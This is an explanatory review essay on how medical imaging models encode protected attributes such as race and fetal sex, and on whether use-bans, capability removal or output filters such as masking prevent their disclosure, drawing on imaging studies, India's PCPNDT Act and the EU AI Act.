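# Restricting uses versus removing capabilities when medical imaging models infer forbidden attributes

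## What it means for a model to infer an attribute nobody asked for

Hospitals and companies train models on medical images for one task, such as measuring a fetus or finding fluid around a lung. The images also carry information about the patient's sex, age or race, and a model trained on them usually picks up some of it even though nobody asked for it. These are protected attributes, meaning personal characteristics that law or ethics forbids using as a basis for certain treatment. A conclusion about one is a forbidden inference where a law, contract or policy prohibits people from drawing or disclosing it.

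Prenatal ultrasound is the older of two examples. A scan can show the sex of a fetus by about the thirteenth week of pregnancy, and some families in India abort the fetus if it is a girl. India's *Pre-Conception & Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques Act* of 1994 (PCPNDT Act), amended in 2003, therefore makes it a crime to tell families the sex. Kshatriya (2026), in *Gujarat accounts for 15.2 pc of India's foetal sex communication cases*, reports 184 such cases nationwide from 2023 to 2025.

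In the newer case, a developer trains a model to find disease in chest X-rays and never mentions race. A second, much smaller program can still work out the patient's race from the model's internal numbers far more often than it would by guessing.

Inferring fetal sex and inferring race raise different concerns. A trained sonographer can see fetal sex on an ultrasound without a model's help, and the harm begins when somebody tells the family. Radiologists do not see race in a chest X-ray, though the hospital often has the patient's race on file. People worry that race might shape a diagnosis without anyone noticing.

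### Encoders, embeddings and probes

A neural network that reads X-rays has two main parts. The encoder turns the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The prediction layer then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a score for each disease. The network in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) was trained to detect 14 chest conditions and produces 1,024 numbers per image. None of these numbers comes with a label such as "heart size" or "race", so nobody can tell what an embedding contains by reading it.

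Researchers use a probe instead. They freeze the encoder so that its weights no longer change, put a small new classifier where the prediction layer was, train it to predict the attribute, and test it on patients it has not seen. They usually report the result as AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose an encoder boils four X-rays down to two numbers each, and the disease in question is pleural effusion, fluid around the lung:

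| Patient | Sex | Effusion | Embedding | Sex probe (first minus second) | Disease layer (first plus second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | female | yes | 3, 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | female | no | 1, 2 | −1 | 3 |
| C | male | yes | 2, 2 | 0 | 4 |
| D | male | no | 0, 3 | −3 | 3 |

There are four ways to pair a woman with a man. The probe gives the woman the higher score in three of them (A against C, A against D, B against D), so its AUROC for sex is 0.75. AUROC measures ranking, not the share of patients labelled correctly. The disease layer uses the same two numbers with different weights and separates sick from healthy perfectly, but its scores are useless for guessing sex. The woman scores higher in one pair, lower in one and the same in two, and since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.5. Someone who holds the embeddings can therefore learn something about sex that a doctor who sees only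 the disease score cannot.

The probe in the table is linear, so it only computes a weighted sum of the embedding's values. A small neural network can find patterns that a linear probe misses, so a failed probe is only weak evidence that the embedding lacks the information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) removed the linearly readable demographic information from the embeddings of RAD-DINO, an encoder built for radiology. A linear probe's score for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still scored 0.994.

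### Present, encoded, used, disclosed

Arguments about these models often confuse four claims: that an attribute is present in the image, that the model encodes it, that it is used in the diagnosis, and that it is disclosed to a person. Evidence for one of these claims is rarely evidence for the next.

An attribute is present in an image if some method could extract it from the pixels. For fetal sex, this depends on timing and the angle of the scan. Borundiya, Navruzyan and colleagues (2021), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Masking Fetal Gender in Ultrasound Images*, cite a clinical study in which accuracy rose from 70.3% at 11 weeks to 98.7% at 12 and 100% at 13. Their own system looks only for the two views that show the genital region. Race is not confined to one part of an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained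 networks directly to recognise self-reported race and found that one ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. The networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. An attribute can therefore be present even when people cannot see it. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, a linear probe on a frozen model extracted more information about patients' sex, age and race than three experienced radiologists could from 480 chest X-rays.

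Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, say that a model encodes group membership if someone can infer the group from its embedding with better than chance accuracy. This standard is easy to meet. Glocker and colleagues probed their disease model for race and got an AUROC of 0.78 for Black patients. They got 0.78 again with an encoder trained only on everyday photographs, and 0.67 with an encoder that had random weights. A positive probe therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a disease model has learned about race, because an encoder that preserves enough detail of the image will also preserve information about race.

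Some of what a model reveals about an attribute comes from the diagnosis itself. If 70% of the women in a data set have a disease and 30% of the men, the diagnosis alone separates the sexes with an AUROC of 0.7, and preventing that would require making the diagnosis wrong. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call this imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what an embedding reveals about an attribute among patients who share the same diagnosis label. In the table, the probe scores the woman higher than the man both in the pair with effusion and in the pair without, so its AUROC within each diagnosis is 1, although its overall AUROC is only 0.75. An audit that used only the overall figure would understate what the embeddings reveal.

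Whether the model uses the attribute depends on the prediction layer. Disease and race may rest on separate features of the embedding. They may share features that the two classifiers weight differently, as sex and effusion do in the table. Or disease and race may be so entangled that a score for one is effectively a score for the other. Glocker and colleagues note that a successful probe rules out separate features but does not show whether the sharing is harmless or the two are entangled. When they inspected their own model by other means, they found no strong evidence that race drove its diagnoses, but cautioned that they could have missed weak links.

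Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) draw a more worrying conclusion in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They ran the same kind of probe on models for X-rays, skin and eye images, found demographic information in all of them, and argue that this encoding leads to unequal performance between groups. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* offers one way to check that claim, by measuring how strongly models encode the attribute and seeing whether the unfairness rises and falls with it.

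Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used a more direct method on 230,697 X-rays from one US hospital. They subtracted from each embedding the part that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, retrained the diagnostic classifier on what remained, and recorded how far its AUROC fell. Sex was easy to read from the embeddings (0.942), yet removing it lowered the diagnostic AUROC by less than 0.001. Removing race (0.83) lowered it by 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read than either (0.774), but removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.018, the most of the 24 attributes tested. Removing race hardly changed the gap in accuracy between racial groups, which averaged 0.069.

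This is good evidence that a model can encode an attribute without using it, at least when a linear classifier is trained on frozen embeddings, the only setup the main test covers. A neural network could still predict sex and race from the treated embeddings, so a more complex classifier might use them. Kim and colleagues also tried nonlinear removal on five attributes, and sex and race again mattered least.

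Disclosure happens when a person learns the attribute, whether or not a model is involved. A sonographer can disclose fetal sex by nodding at the screen, which is why the Indian statute covers "words, signs or in any other manner". A chest X-ray model can encode race for years without disclosing it, if no screen displays a patient's race and no one has trained a probe to extract it.

### What each safeguard acts on

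A use-ban is a rule against drawing, disclosing or acting on an inference, but it leaves the technology able to make that inference. Capability removal is any change to a model meant to make it unable to reveal an attribute. An output filter is a component that blocks or hides a forbidden result without changing the underlying model. Masking, which covers part of an image, is one kind of output filter.

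A use-ban governs whether people disclose an inferred attribute and what they do with it. It does little to stop a network from relying on race in a diagnosis, since the people bound by the rule may not know that this is happening. Capability removal targets encoding, in the hope that information can't be used or disclosed once it is gone. The results from Kim and colleagues show that this does little for fairness if the classifier was hardly using race, because deleting race then has little effect on who gets a worse diagnosis. An output filter blocks disclosure only through the screen it controls. Rules and changes to the model leave the original image as it was, and a mask alters only the displayed copy.

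### Who the safeguard has to stop

Most people who work with these systems have no interest in the forbidden attribute, but an adversarial user will work around a safeguard to get it. How hard that is depends on what the user controls.

- Some users control nothing and see only the product's output, as a relative does who watches the screen during a scan. Borundiya and colleagues showed a medical expert 100 still images with their mask in place. The expert could name the sex in 5% of them, and every success came from an image on which the mask had failed to appear.
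- The operator of the scanning device chooses the angle, the moment and how long to keep looking, and can go on until the filter slips. Such an operator may own the machine outright. Mishra and Jain, in *Online tech sales fuel sex-selective abortions in India*, describe covert sex-determination networks that rely on portable ultrasound devices from unregulated online sellers.
- Research partners increasingly exchange embeddings in place of images. He and colleagues consider an attacker who holds a set of embeddings and already knows the attribute for some of the patients, for instance a hospital with clinical records of its own cases. That is all it takes to train a probe and apply it to everybody else's patients.
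- With the model's weights, a user can change the encoder itself and try to train a deleted skill back into it. Developers can withhold the weights. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* examines a chest X-ray encoder available only through an interface that takes in images and returns embeddings, so that customers can probe it but not retrain it.
- A user with the raw images and a different model can ignore the protected model altogether. Gichoya and colleagues were in this position, though with no ill intent: they had X-rays with race labels and trained their own networks.

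These users can't be ranked from least to most capable, because each may lack knowledge or data that another has. The owner of a portable scanner may know nothing about embeddings, and a hospital with a file of embeddings may never see another hospital's images, so a safeguard that works against one can be irrelevant to the other.

### Four positions

Four positions follow. The first is to forbid the use and enforce the rule, which India's Supreme Court called essential in a judgment that The Pioneer reported in *Strict enforcement of PCPNDT Act needed* (2026). The second is to remove the capability, following the principle of least privilege that He and colleagues invoke, under which whoever receives the data should be able to infer only what the authorised task needs. Third, Borundiya and colleagues would filter what the device shows. Fourth, Petersen and colleagues, like Gichoya and colleagues,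 would leave the encoded attribute in the model and judge the model by how well it serves each group of patients. The four positions differ on what bans on fetal sex determination have achieved, what removal leaves behind, how much it reduces diagnostic accuracy, and which safeguard still works against a user determined to get the answer.

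## How much medical images and models reveal

All four positions rest on assumptions about how much information there is to forbid, remove or hide. Much of the debate about race goes back to Gichoya and colleagues, who gathered nine sets of images and trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They treated race as a social category, not a biological one. They included only Asian, Black and White patients because other groups were too small or the hospitals had recorded them inconsistently.

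### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

A network can score well by learning patterns specific to one hospital, so Gichoya and colleagues also tested their chest X-ray and CT networks on images from places that had supplied no training data. The chest X-ray figures below are AUROCs for one network design and cover all three racial groups. The other rows are for distinguishing Black patients from White patients.

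| Images | Patients | Same source as training | New source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 53,073, 65,400 and 90,518 in three sets | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 512 in the main set, 254 and 560 elsewhere | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | – |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.91 | – |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 | – |

The hand X-ray result is the least reliable in the table because the test set held only about 140 images and the paper elsewhere gives 0.91 for the same experiment. The chest X-ray result is much more reliable, since it held in every pairing of the three large collections.

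Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the networks were detecting something else that differs between racial groups, such as body weight, breast density or the frequency of heart disease. They tried to predict race from the suspected factor alone, and they checked whether the image network could still predict race among patients who were alike in that factor.

Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance, while the image networks scored between 0.92 and 0.99 within groups of similar body-mass index. Diagnosis labels alone gave at most 0.61, and among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, the network still scored between 0.91 and 0.95, depending on the racial group. For mammograms, breast density gave 0.54 alone and 0.61 with age, while the images gave 0.81. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Black patients have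 denser bones on average, so the team also clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone appears. The networks still scored 0.96 and 0.94 for Black patients in two of the collections, though some bone may have remained visible.

These tests rule out each candidate as the main explanation. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what the networks did detect, and they allow that several features together might account for part of the result.

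They then degraded the images to see when the networks would stop detecting race. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and blurs detail, and the networks kept working until the images were badly degraded to the human eye too. A high-pass filter leaves only edges and fine texture, and the scores stayed high long after the anatomy had become unrecognisable. Both coarse and fine structure therefore contain information about race. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels made little difference, with the AUROC still above 0.95, and even 4 × 4 images gave results better than chance.

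Damaging the images did lower the AUROC, to between 0.74 and 0.80 with added noise and to between 0.64 and 0.72 with blurring. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that no reasonable loss of quality would solve the problem. Judging by their figures, heavy damage seems to remove much of the signal but never all of it, and damage on that scale would very likely affect diagnosis too.

In an earlier study, Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66 when predicting race from 1,296 chest X-rays from a different hospital. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that the method explains the difference, because Jabbour's team took a network already trained on other collections and adjusted only its final layers. If that is right, training a whole network to recognise race extracts far more information about race than adding a new layer to a network built for something else.

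### Models trained only to find disease

The networks in Gichoya's main experiments were trained on race labels. Their scores show that the images contain information about race, but a network trained only on disease labels might discard it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) investigated this with the same patients as Gichoya's team in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, an earlier version of their chest X-ray study.

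Their probe for race on the disease model did about as well for White (0.78) and Asian (0.80) patients as for Black patients. They then trained a second disease model on X-rays of White patients only, and a probe on its encoder still scored 0.79 for both Black and Asian patients. Probes for sex scored above 0.90, even on an encoder trained only on men. An encoder can thus carry information about a group missing from its training data, so a developer can't prevent it from encoding sex or race by training it on patients of only one sex or race.

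Training a network only on disease does lose some of the information about race and sex. Glocker and colleagues trained another network on disease, sex and race together, and its AUROC was on average about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex than that of the probes on the disease-only models. Detection of pleural effusion hardly changed (0.86 against 0.87 on one of the two collections). They take this as a hint that information about sex and race does not help the diagnosis, though they also raise the objection that a disease model that already recognised both would gain nothing from being trained on them.

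To look for more direct signs, they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which embeddings vary most. They plotted the patients along those directions, coloured by disease, sex, race and age. In the disease-only model, sick and healthy patients separated clearly along the first direction. Sex and race formed no obvious pattern in the embeddings or the disease scores, even though a probe could detect both. Younger patients did gather at the "no finding" end, which makes sense because older people are ill more often.

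In the network trained on all three tasks, the embeddings were clearly separated by sex and race. The first direction mainly reflected sex, the second disease, and the third and fourth race. Because these directions are at right angles, a prediction layer can use the disease direction and be largely unaffected by the others. Sex and race again showed no obvious pattern along the disease direction.

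The lack of a visible pattern in the plots is weak evidence that an attribute is absent. Scores for pleural effusion were slightly shifted for Black patients in both networks, and statistical tests found some other links between race and the disease scores. The plots also show only the directions with the most variation, and an attribute may be encoded in one of the hundreds of others. *Fairness and robustness of CLIP-based models for chest X-rays* (2025) reports that classifiers could predict the sensitive attributes from the embeddings of models trained on paired images and text, even though plots of those embeddings showed no such pattern.

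### A model and three radiologists

Radiologists have long assumed that they cannot tell a patient's race from an X-ray, and *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested that assumption. The vision-language model it studied, CheXzero, learned by matching chest X-rays to their written reports, without any list of diagnoses or patient characteristics. The researchers picked 480 X-rays from a Boston hospital, balanced by sex, age and race. Three radiologists with more than ten years of experience in chest imaging had to choose a sex, an age band and a race for every image.

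A linear probe on CheXzero reached an AUROC of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. The radiologists did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and only slightly better than guessing on race.

The comparison somewhat favours the model. CheXzero had trained on images from the same hospital, and the probe had learned from labelled examples. The radiologists might do better with practice, which the researchers deliberately did not give them.

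A person with access to a model that accepts text, such as CheXzero, could infer an attribute without training a probe. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* also tested CheXzero with sentences such as "The patient's gender is male" and measured how well each one matched the image. This worked less well than the probe but still beat chance for most groups, across five collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

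### Foundation models in 2025 and 2026

CheXzero is one of a growing number of foundation models, which developers train once on a very large dataset and other people reuse for many tasks. Every product built on such a model's embeddings inherits the information those embeddings contain.

Models vary in how much they reveal about patients. Kim and colleagues found probe scores for race from 0.71 in the weakest of six encoders to 0.90 in the strongest. Four of the six had learned from everyday images rather than medical ones, which fits what Glocker's team had seen. Kim and colleagues also used a linear formula to predict patients' ages, and it explained 55.5% of the variation.

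In their data, a diagnostic classifier seemed to depend more on encoded attributes that were statistically linked to the findings it predicted. Removing age from the embeddings lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.012, more than ten times the effect of removing sex. Older patients more often have an enlarged heart or fluid in and around the lungs, and these changes are visible on the X-ray. Sex has little to do with the ten findings in the study. Across all 24 attributes, the strength of an attribute's link to a finding accounted for about half of the variation in how much the classifier depended on that attribute. The attributes ranked in almost the same order for all six encoders, so the order seems to come from the patients more than from the design of the model. Many of these patients were in intensive or emergency care, so the order might differ in a screening clinic.

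*Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* (Santos, Marzullo and colleagues, 2025) examined two encoders, CXR Foundation and BiomedCLIP, which represent an X-ray as 1,376 and 512 numbers, respectively. Small neural networks could predict age, sex, ethnicity and type of health insurance from these numbers. X-rays don't show insurance directly, so the networks must have relied on information correlated with it. Age is a likely example, since public insurance in the United States covers most people over 65.

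To find where the embedding holds demographic information, Santos and colleagues ranked its numbers by how much they contributed to the prediction, deleted the top 10%, 20% and finally 50%, and retrained the classifier each time. With half of the numbers gone, the AUROC for sex had dropped by less than 0.01, and the AUROCs for the other attributes had barely changed. They conclude that the embedding stores demographic information many times over.

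*SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit that runs 13 tests for demographic signals in embeddings, checked for conditional leakage among patients with matching diagnoses. On one X-ray collection, an average of 6.6 tests still detected sex and 6.3 detected race. But three of the tests flag everything. Without them, the averages are 3.6 and 3.3 out of ten, which the developers call moderate. This is evidence of leakage, but weaker than the raw counts imply.

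Askari and Golnari obtained a near-perfect probe score for patient sex from RAD-DINO, but the images came from a collection that was part of the encoder's training data, so they treat their results on that collection as an upper bound.

A claim that a model encodes age is incomplete unless it specifies the layer and the patients. In *Shortcut or Overlap* (2026), a linear formula applied to the embeddings of RETFound, an encoder for photographs of the retina, explained 65% of the variation in patients' ages in one collection. With the same encoder, the figure was only 18% in another collection. A second encoder, Dual-IFM, retained some information about age in its middle layers, but its final layer held none that a linear formula could use.

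General-purpose chatbots are a counterexample. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Stability of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested several of them on estimating age and sex from hand X-rays. Most did no better than chance on sex, and all were off by more than ten years on average for age. Their developers have since released stronger models. More importantly, the test only measured what the models disclose when asked, and nobody trained a probe on the embeddings to see what they contain.

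### Fetal sex, week by week

Clinicians knew that ultrasound can reveal fetal sex long before anyone trained a neural network to detect it. Their first attempts, in the late 1970s, worked only from about the 30th week of pregnancy. *The Predictive Accuracy of Anogenital Distance and Genital Tubercle Angle* (Alfuraih, Almajem and Alsolai, 2024) reports that 54 to 63% of those early scans were inconclusive, but examiners who could see the genitals were right almost every time.

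Modern ultrasound machines can show the sex of a fetus months earlier than older ones could. The penis and the clitoris are about the same size until after the 14th week, so early scans rely on the direction of the genital tubercle, the small bud that develops into either organ. It points upwards in boys and downwards in girls. Accuracy rises steeply between weeks 11 and 13, and it reached 100% in the clinical study that Borundiya and colleagues cite.

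Alfuraih and colleagues got less impressive results from stored images of 312 fetuses at two Saudi hospitals, all between 11 weeks and 13 weeks and 6 days. The distance between the base of the tubercle and the rump averaged 7.16 mm in boys and 4.42 mm in girls. A formula based on this distance, adjusted for the length of the fetus, classified 89.4% correctly, and the angle of the tubercle classified 88.1% correctly. Because the team used stored images, they could not wait for the fetus to turn, as an examiner can at a live scan.

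These figures cover only the favourable cases. About two thirds of the records lacked the side view that the measurement requires, and the team excluded another 12 fetuses because the genital region was hard to see. Published cutoffs between the sexes also vary, from 4.5 to 6.0 mm. An earlier Saudi study of somewhat younger fetuses identified only 69% of one sex and 60% of the other.

Researchers have built automatic classifiers of fetal sex from small image collections. *PFP-LHCINCA* (Kaplan, Ekinci and colleagues, 2022) used 671 second-trimester images from one Turkish hospital, one for each pregnancy. Before the software processed an image, a radiologist had found the right view and zoomed in on the genitals. The program cut each image into small patches, described their texture and edges with 99,572 numbers, kept the 498 most useful ones and compared each new image with the most similar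 known ones. It identified the sex correctly 99.11% of the time.

That figure is probably optimistic. Kaplan and colleagues chose the 498 numbers and tuned the classifier on the same 671 images they used to measure accuracy, and they did not test it at a second hospital. The earlier image classifiers they list used even fewer images. One achieved 63% on 89 images, and another, working with 100 images, reported 94% for boys and 90% for girls. This is much less evidence than the hundreds of thousands of X-rays behind the findings on race. Still, it suggests that a computer, like a sonographer, can easily identify the sex once somebody has captured a clear view of the genitals.

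### Can a scan reveal sex without showing the genitals?

Boys and girls differ in other ways before birth. De Zwarte, Teeuw and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Segmentation of Fetal Intracranial Volume in Three-Dimensional Ultrasound Using Deep Learning*, trained a network to measure the space inside the skull and applied it to 1,762 fetuses in the Netherlands. At 20 weeks the average was 81.7 mL for boys and 80.8 mL for girls. This difference was statistically reliable only after adjusting for age, because the boys were scanned about a day earlier in pregnancy. By 30 weeks the gap had widened, with averages of 257.0 mL for boys and 245.1 mL for girls.

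A difference between group averages is not a prediction about an individual. At 30 weeks the boys ranged from 185 to 342 mL and the girls from 177 to 317 mL, so almost any volume could belong to either. If the measurements in each group follow a bell curve, one can work out how well they separate the sexes:

AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

m₁ and m₂ are the two averages, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations (how widely individuals scatter around the average), and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For the distance that Alfuraih and colleagues measured, the averages differ by 2.74 mm and the standard deviations are 1.40 and 1.05 mm. The formula gives 0.94, close to the 0.931 they observed.

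Skull growth, by contrast, predicts fetal sex poorly. Between the two scans, boys gained 3.15 mL a day and girls 3.03, with standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.39, which gives an AUROC of about 0.59. The volume at 30 weeks does slightly better, at roughly 0.65 if the scatter is estimated from the standard errors that de Zwarte and colleagues report, but guesses based on head size would still often be wrong.

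A network might do better by combining head size with many other small differences. De Zwarte and colleagues cite one reason for doubt, a study by Namburete and colleagues which suggests that the parts of the brain don't differ between the sexes before the 31st week once overall brain size is taken into account. But Kaplan and colleagues mention one result in the other direction, a classifier that predicted fetal sex from 1,000 recordings of heart sounds with 91 to 93% accuracy. Heart sounds are not images, and if several recordings came from the same pregnancy, the classifier may have recognised the fetus rather than its sex.

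A direct test would be to train a network on ultrasound images that leave out the genital region and see whether it can still predict the sex. Neither Kaplan's team nor de Zwarte's did this, and Kaplan and colleagues describe no earlier image classifier that worked that way, so these studies provide no evidence that it can be done. It may still be possible, since networks can predict race from X-rays, where doctors thought it was absent, and an adult's sex from a photograph of the retina.

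### Spread and localised signals

Present evidence suggests that information about race is spread across a chest X-ray, while information about sex is concentrated in one area of a fetal scan. Covering any one spot on a chest X-ray would therefore not hide the patient's race. Gichoya and colleagues divided X-rays into a grid of nine squares and removed one at a time, and the networks still predicted race whichever square was missing. Networks did better on the area outside the lungs than on the lungs alone, and best on both together. When the team covered the regions that had most influenced a prediction, the AUROC fell, but never below 0.67.

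Evidence of fetal sex in ultrasound images is mostly confined to one small region of the body and is visible only from certain angles. Alfuraih and colleagues could not take their measurements without the right view. Any evidence from the rest of the body, including skull size, is much weaker. A safeguard for ultrasound can therefore target that one region, which an engineer can cover and an operator can seek out.

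## The case for forbidding the use

An ultrasound machine that can show a malformed spine can also show the sex of the fetus. Supporters of a use-ban conclude that the state should leave the machine as it is and regulate the people who use it. Indian legislators made this argument in the statement of reasons for the Parliament of India's *Pre-natal Diagnostic Techniques (Regulation and Prevention of Misuse) Amendment Act, 2002* (2003). Ultrasound and amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, help doctors find genetic disorders and malformations, but doctors were also using both "on a large scale" to identify female fetuses, which families then aborted. Parliament wanted to stop this practice while keeping the tests available for diagnosing disorders.

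On this view, a rule against revealing the sex addresses the harm more directly than changing the equipment would, because the harm begins only when somebody learns it. If the rule works as intended, it also has no downside for the patient, because the doctor can still use the whole image for diagnosis.

A ban can also cover methods that nobody has invented yet. If an engineer hides the genitals on one scanner, other scanners and tests of the mother's blood can still reveal the sex of the fetus. A legislature can forbid all of these methods if it defines the offence by its result. India's definition of sex selection includes the "provision of anything" meant to make a child of one sex more likely, and its advertising ban covers prenatal sex determination "by any means whatsoever, scientific or otherwise".

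Some supporters add a moral argument that would justify the law against sex selection even if it prevented few abortions. Justice Ranjana Desai of the Bombay High Court wrote that sex selection "insults and humiliates womanhood" and called this perhaps the greatest argument for a total ban. *Compilation and Analysis of Case Law on Pre-Conception and Pre-Natal Diagnostics Techniques* (2013), a handbook for judges by Phansalkar Joshi, has the passage on its cover. The moral argument is not evidence that the law is effective at preventing abortions.

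### How India's ban works

The PCPNDT Act, as amended by India's Parliament, backs its central prohibition with a licensing system. Only registered clinics, laboratories and counselling centres may carry out prenatal tests, and they may employ only people with the prescribed qualifications. A vehicle carrying a portable scanner counts as a clinic. Officials known as Appropriate Authorities grant registrations and can suspend them, without notice if they think the public interest requires it.

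Even a registered clinic may test only for medical reasons: chromosomal abnormalities, genetic metabolic diseases, inherited blood disorders, sex-linked genetic diseases, congenital anomalies, and any others a national supervisory board adds. The practitioner must also record in writing why the patient qualifies. The Act gives four grounds: she is over 35, she has lost two or more pregnancies, she has been exposed to something that can harm a fetus, or the couple has a family history of certain disabilities or genetic disease. A healthy woman of 25 in her first pregnancy meets none of these, so a routine scan for her is lawful only because the board can add further grounds.

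The Act separately prohibits conducting a test to determine the sex of a fetus and communicating the sex to the woman, her relatives or anyone else. A sonographer who happens to notice the sex while measuring a thigh bone has not broken the first rule, but still may not disclose it. The wording of the second rule contains no exception, even for a doctor looking for a sex-linked disease. Husbands and other relatives commit an offence if they encourage a test for a purpose the Act does not permit.

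Someone can tell a patient the sex of the fetus aloud without leaving a record, so the system relies heavily on paperwork. Clinics must fill in Form F for every ultrasound examination of a pregnant woman. *'Patriarchal Preference For Male Child Continues'* (Shrivastava, 2026) lists its contents as details of the patient and the pregnancy, the medical reason for the scan, and declarations that nobody disclosed the sex. If an entry is missing or wrong, the law presumes that the person who did the scan broke the rules on determining or communicating sex, unless that person proves otherwise. Clinics normally keep the records for two years. The authorities may inspect them at any reasonable time, and may search the premises and seize documents if they suspect an offence.

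The advertising ban is just as broad, covering the internet, labels, wall paintings and any message conveyed by "signal, light, sound, smoke or gas".

| Offender | First offence, maximum | Later offences, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor, clinic owner or clinic employee | 3 years in prison and 10,000 rupees | 5 years and 50,000 rupees |
| Person who seeks an unlawful test | 3 years and 50,000 rupees | 5 years and 100,000 rupees |
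| Advertiser | 3 years and 10,000 rupees | No separate maximum |

The customer thus risks a larger fine than the doctor, but the doctor can also lose the right to practise. The state medical council is to remove the doctor from its register for five years after a first conviction and permanently after a second. It can suspend the doctor's registration earlier, once a court has framed charges. The pregnant woman usually escapes punishment, because the penalty for seeking a test does not apply to a woman who was forced to have it, and courts must presume that her husband or another relative forced her unless someone proves otherwise.

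### Why Parliament rewrote the law in 2003

A. Raja, then a junior health minister, explained the history of India's law on prenatal testing in the Lok Sabha's *Discussion on the Pre-Natal Diagnostic Techniques (Regulation and Prevention of Misuse) Amendment* (2002), a debate in the lower house of parliament. Doctors in India had used tests that reveal fetal sex since 1975, mainly to look for genetic abnormalities. In 1986 the Mumbai-based Forum Against Sex Determination and Sex Pre-selection began to campaign against their misuse, and two years later the state of Maharashtra passed the country's first ban. Parliament based the national Act of 1994, which took effect on 1 January 1996, on Maharashtra's law.

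The 1994 Act covered tests during pregnancy, but by 2002 researchers were developing ways to choose a child's sex before conception. Raja also wanted the Act to cover ultrasound more explicitly, because clinics were secretly using their machines for sex determination. Parliament had to rewrite the Act in broader terms, which weakens the claim that a law can reach technologies that don't exist yet. The broader terms do seem to cover some uses of AI. A technician who ran an image classifier on a stored scan and told the family the predicted sex would break the ban on communicating sex, whatever software was involved.

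The other problem was enforcement. Raja told the house that offenders went unpunished because the doctor and the customer colluded. Another member, Minati Sen, complained that the Medical Council of India still refused to hold doctors responsible for sex determination tests without proof of intent. The amendment made that defence much harder by requiring a record of each scan and treating errors in the record as violations. It also gave the authorities powers of search, raised the penalties and created supervisory boards in the states.

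India's Supreme Court had pressed for these changes and ordered the government to implement the Act strictly. The amended version came into force on 14 February 2003. In 2006, the Voluntary Health Association of Punjab asked the court for wide-ranging directions on how to apply the law. The court closed that case only in November 2026, citing the amendments made in the meantime (Anjum, 2026, *Supreme Court Disposes Of 2006 Plea Seeking Better Implementation Of PC&PNDT Act*).

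### Controlling who can buy a scanner

The 2003 amendment also added section 3B, which forbids selling an ultrasound machine, scanner or other equipment "capable of detecting sex of foetus" to a buyer who is not registered under the Act. A seller breaks this rule even if the buyer never scans a pregnant woman.

India's law therefore combines a ban on disclosure with restrictions on who can obtain a machine, but it doesn't change the machine itself. Any success or failure of the Indian system is evidence about this combination, not about the ban on disclosure alone.

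The phrase "capable of detecting" is broad. Nearly any ultrasound machine good enough for obstetrics can show fetal sex, so in practice section 3B is a licensing rule for the whole class of machines. But the section refers only to selling, so it is unclear what happens when somebody lends or builds a scanner. It is also unclear whether software counts as "equipment". If it does not, someone could lawfully sell an unregistered buyer a program that reads fetal sex from saved images, though telling a family the answer would still be illegal.

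### A use-ban written for AI

*Article 5* (2024) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems for one kind of biometric categorisation, in which software sorts people one by one, using biometric data about each of them, to work out their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Like India's law, it restricts supply as well as use. Companies may not put such a system on the market or into service for this purpose, and nobody may use one for it.

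Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 30*, a law firm's copy of the explanatory text, gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour. The definition of biometric categorisation also excludes functions that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons, such as a shopping filter that shows customers how a product would look on them.

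It is uncertain whether medical images are biometric data in this sense. The recital mentions faces and fingerprints. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, the European Commission's guidelines list sorting patients' images by skin or eye colour as permitted labelling, because it can help diagnose some cancers. The example would make little sense if no medical image were biometric data. But it probably refers to photographs, and a court might take a different view of X-rays.

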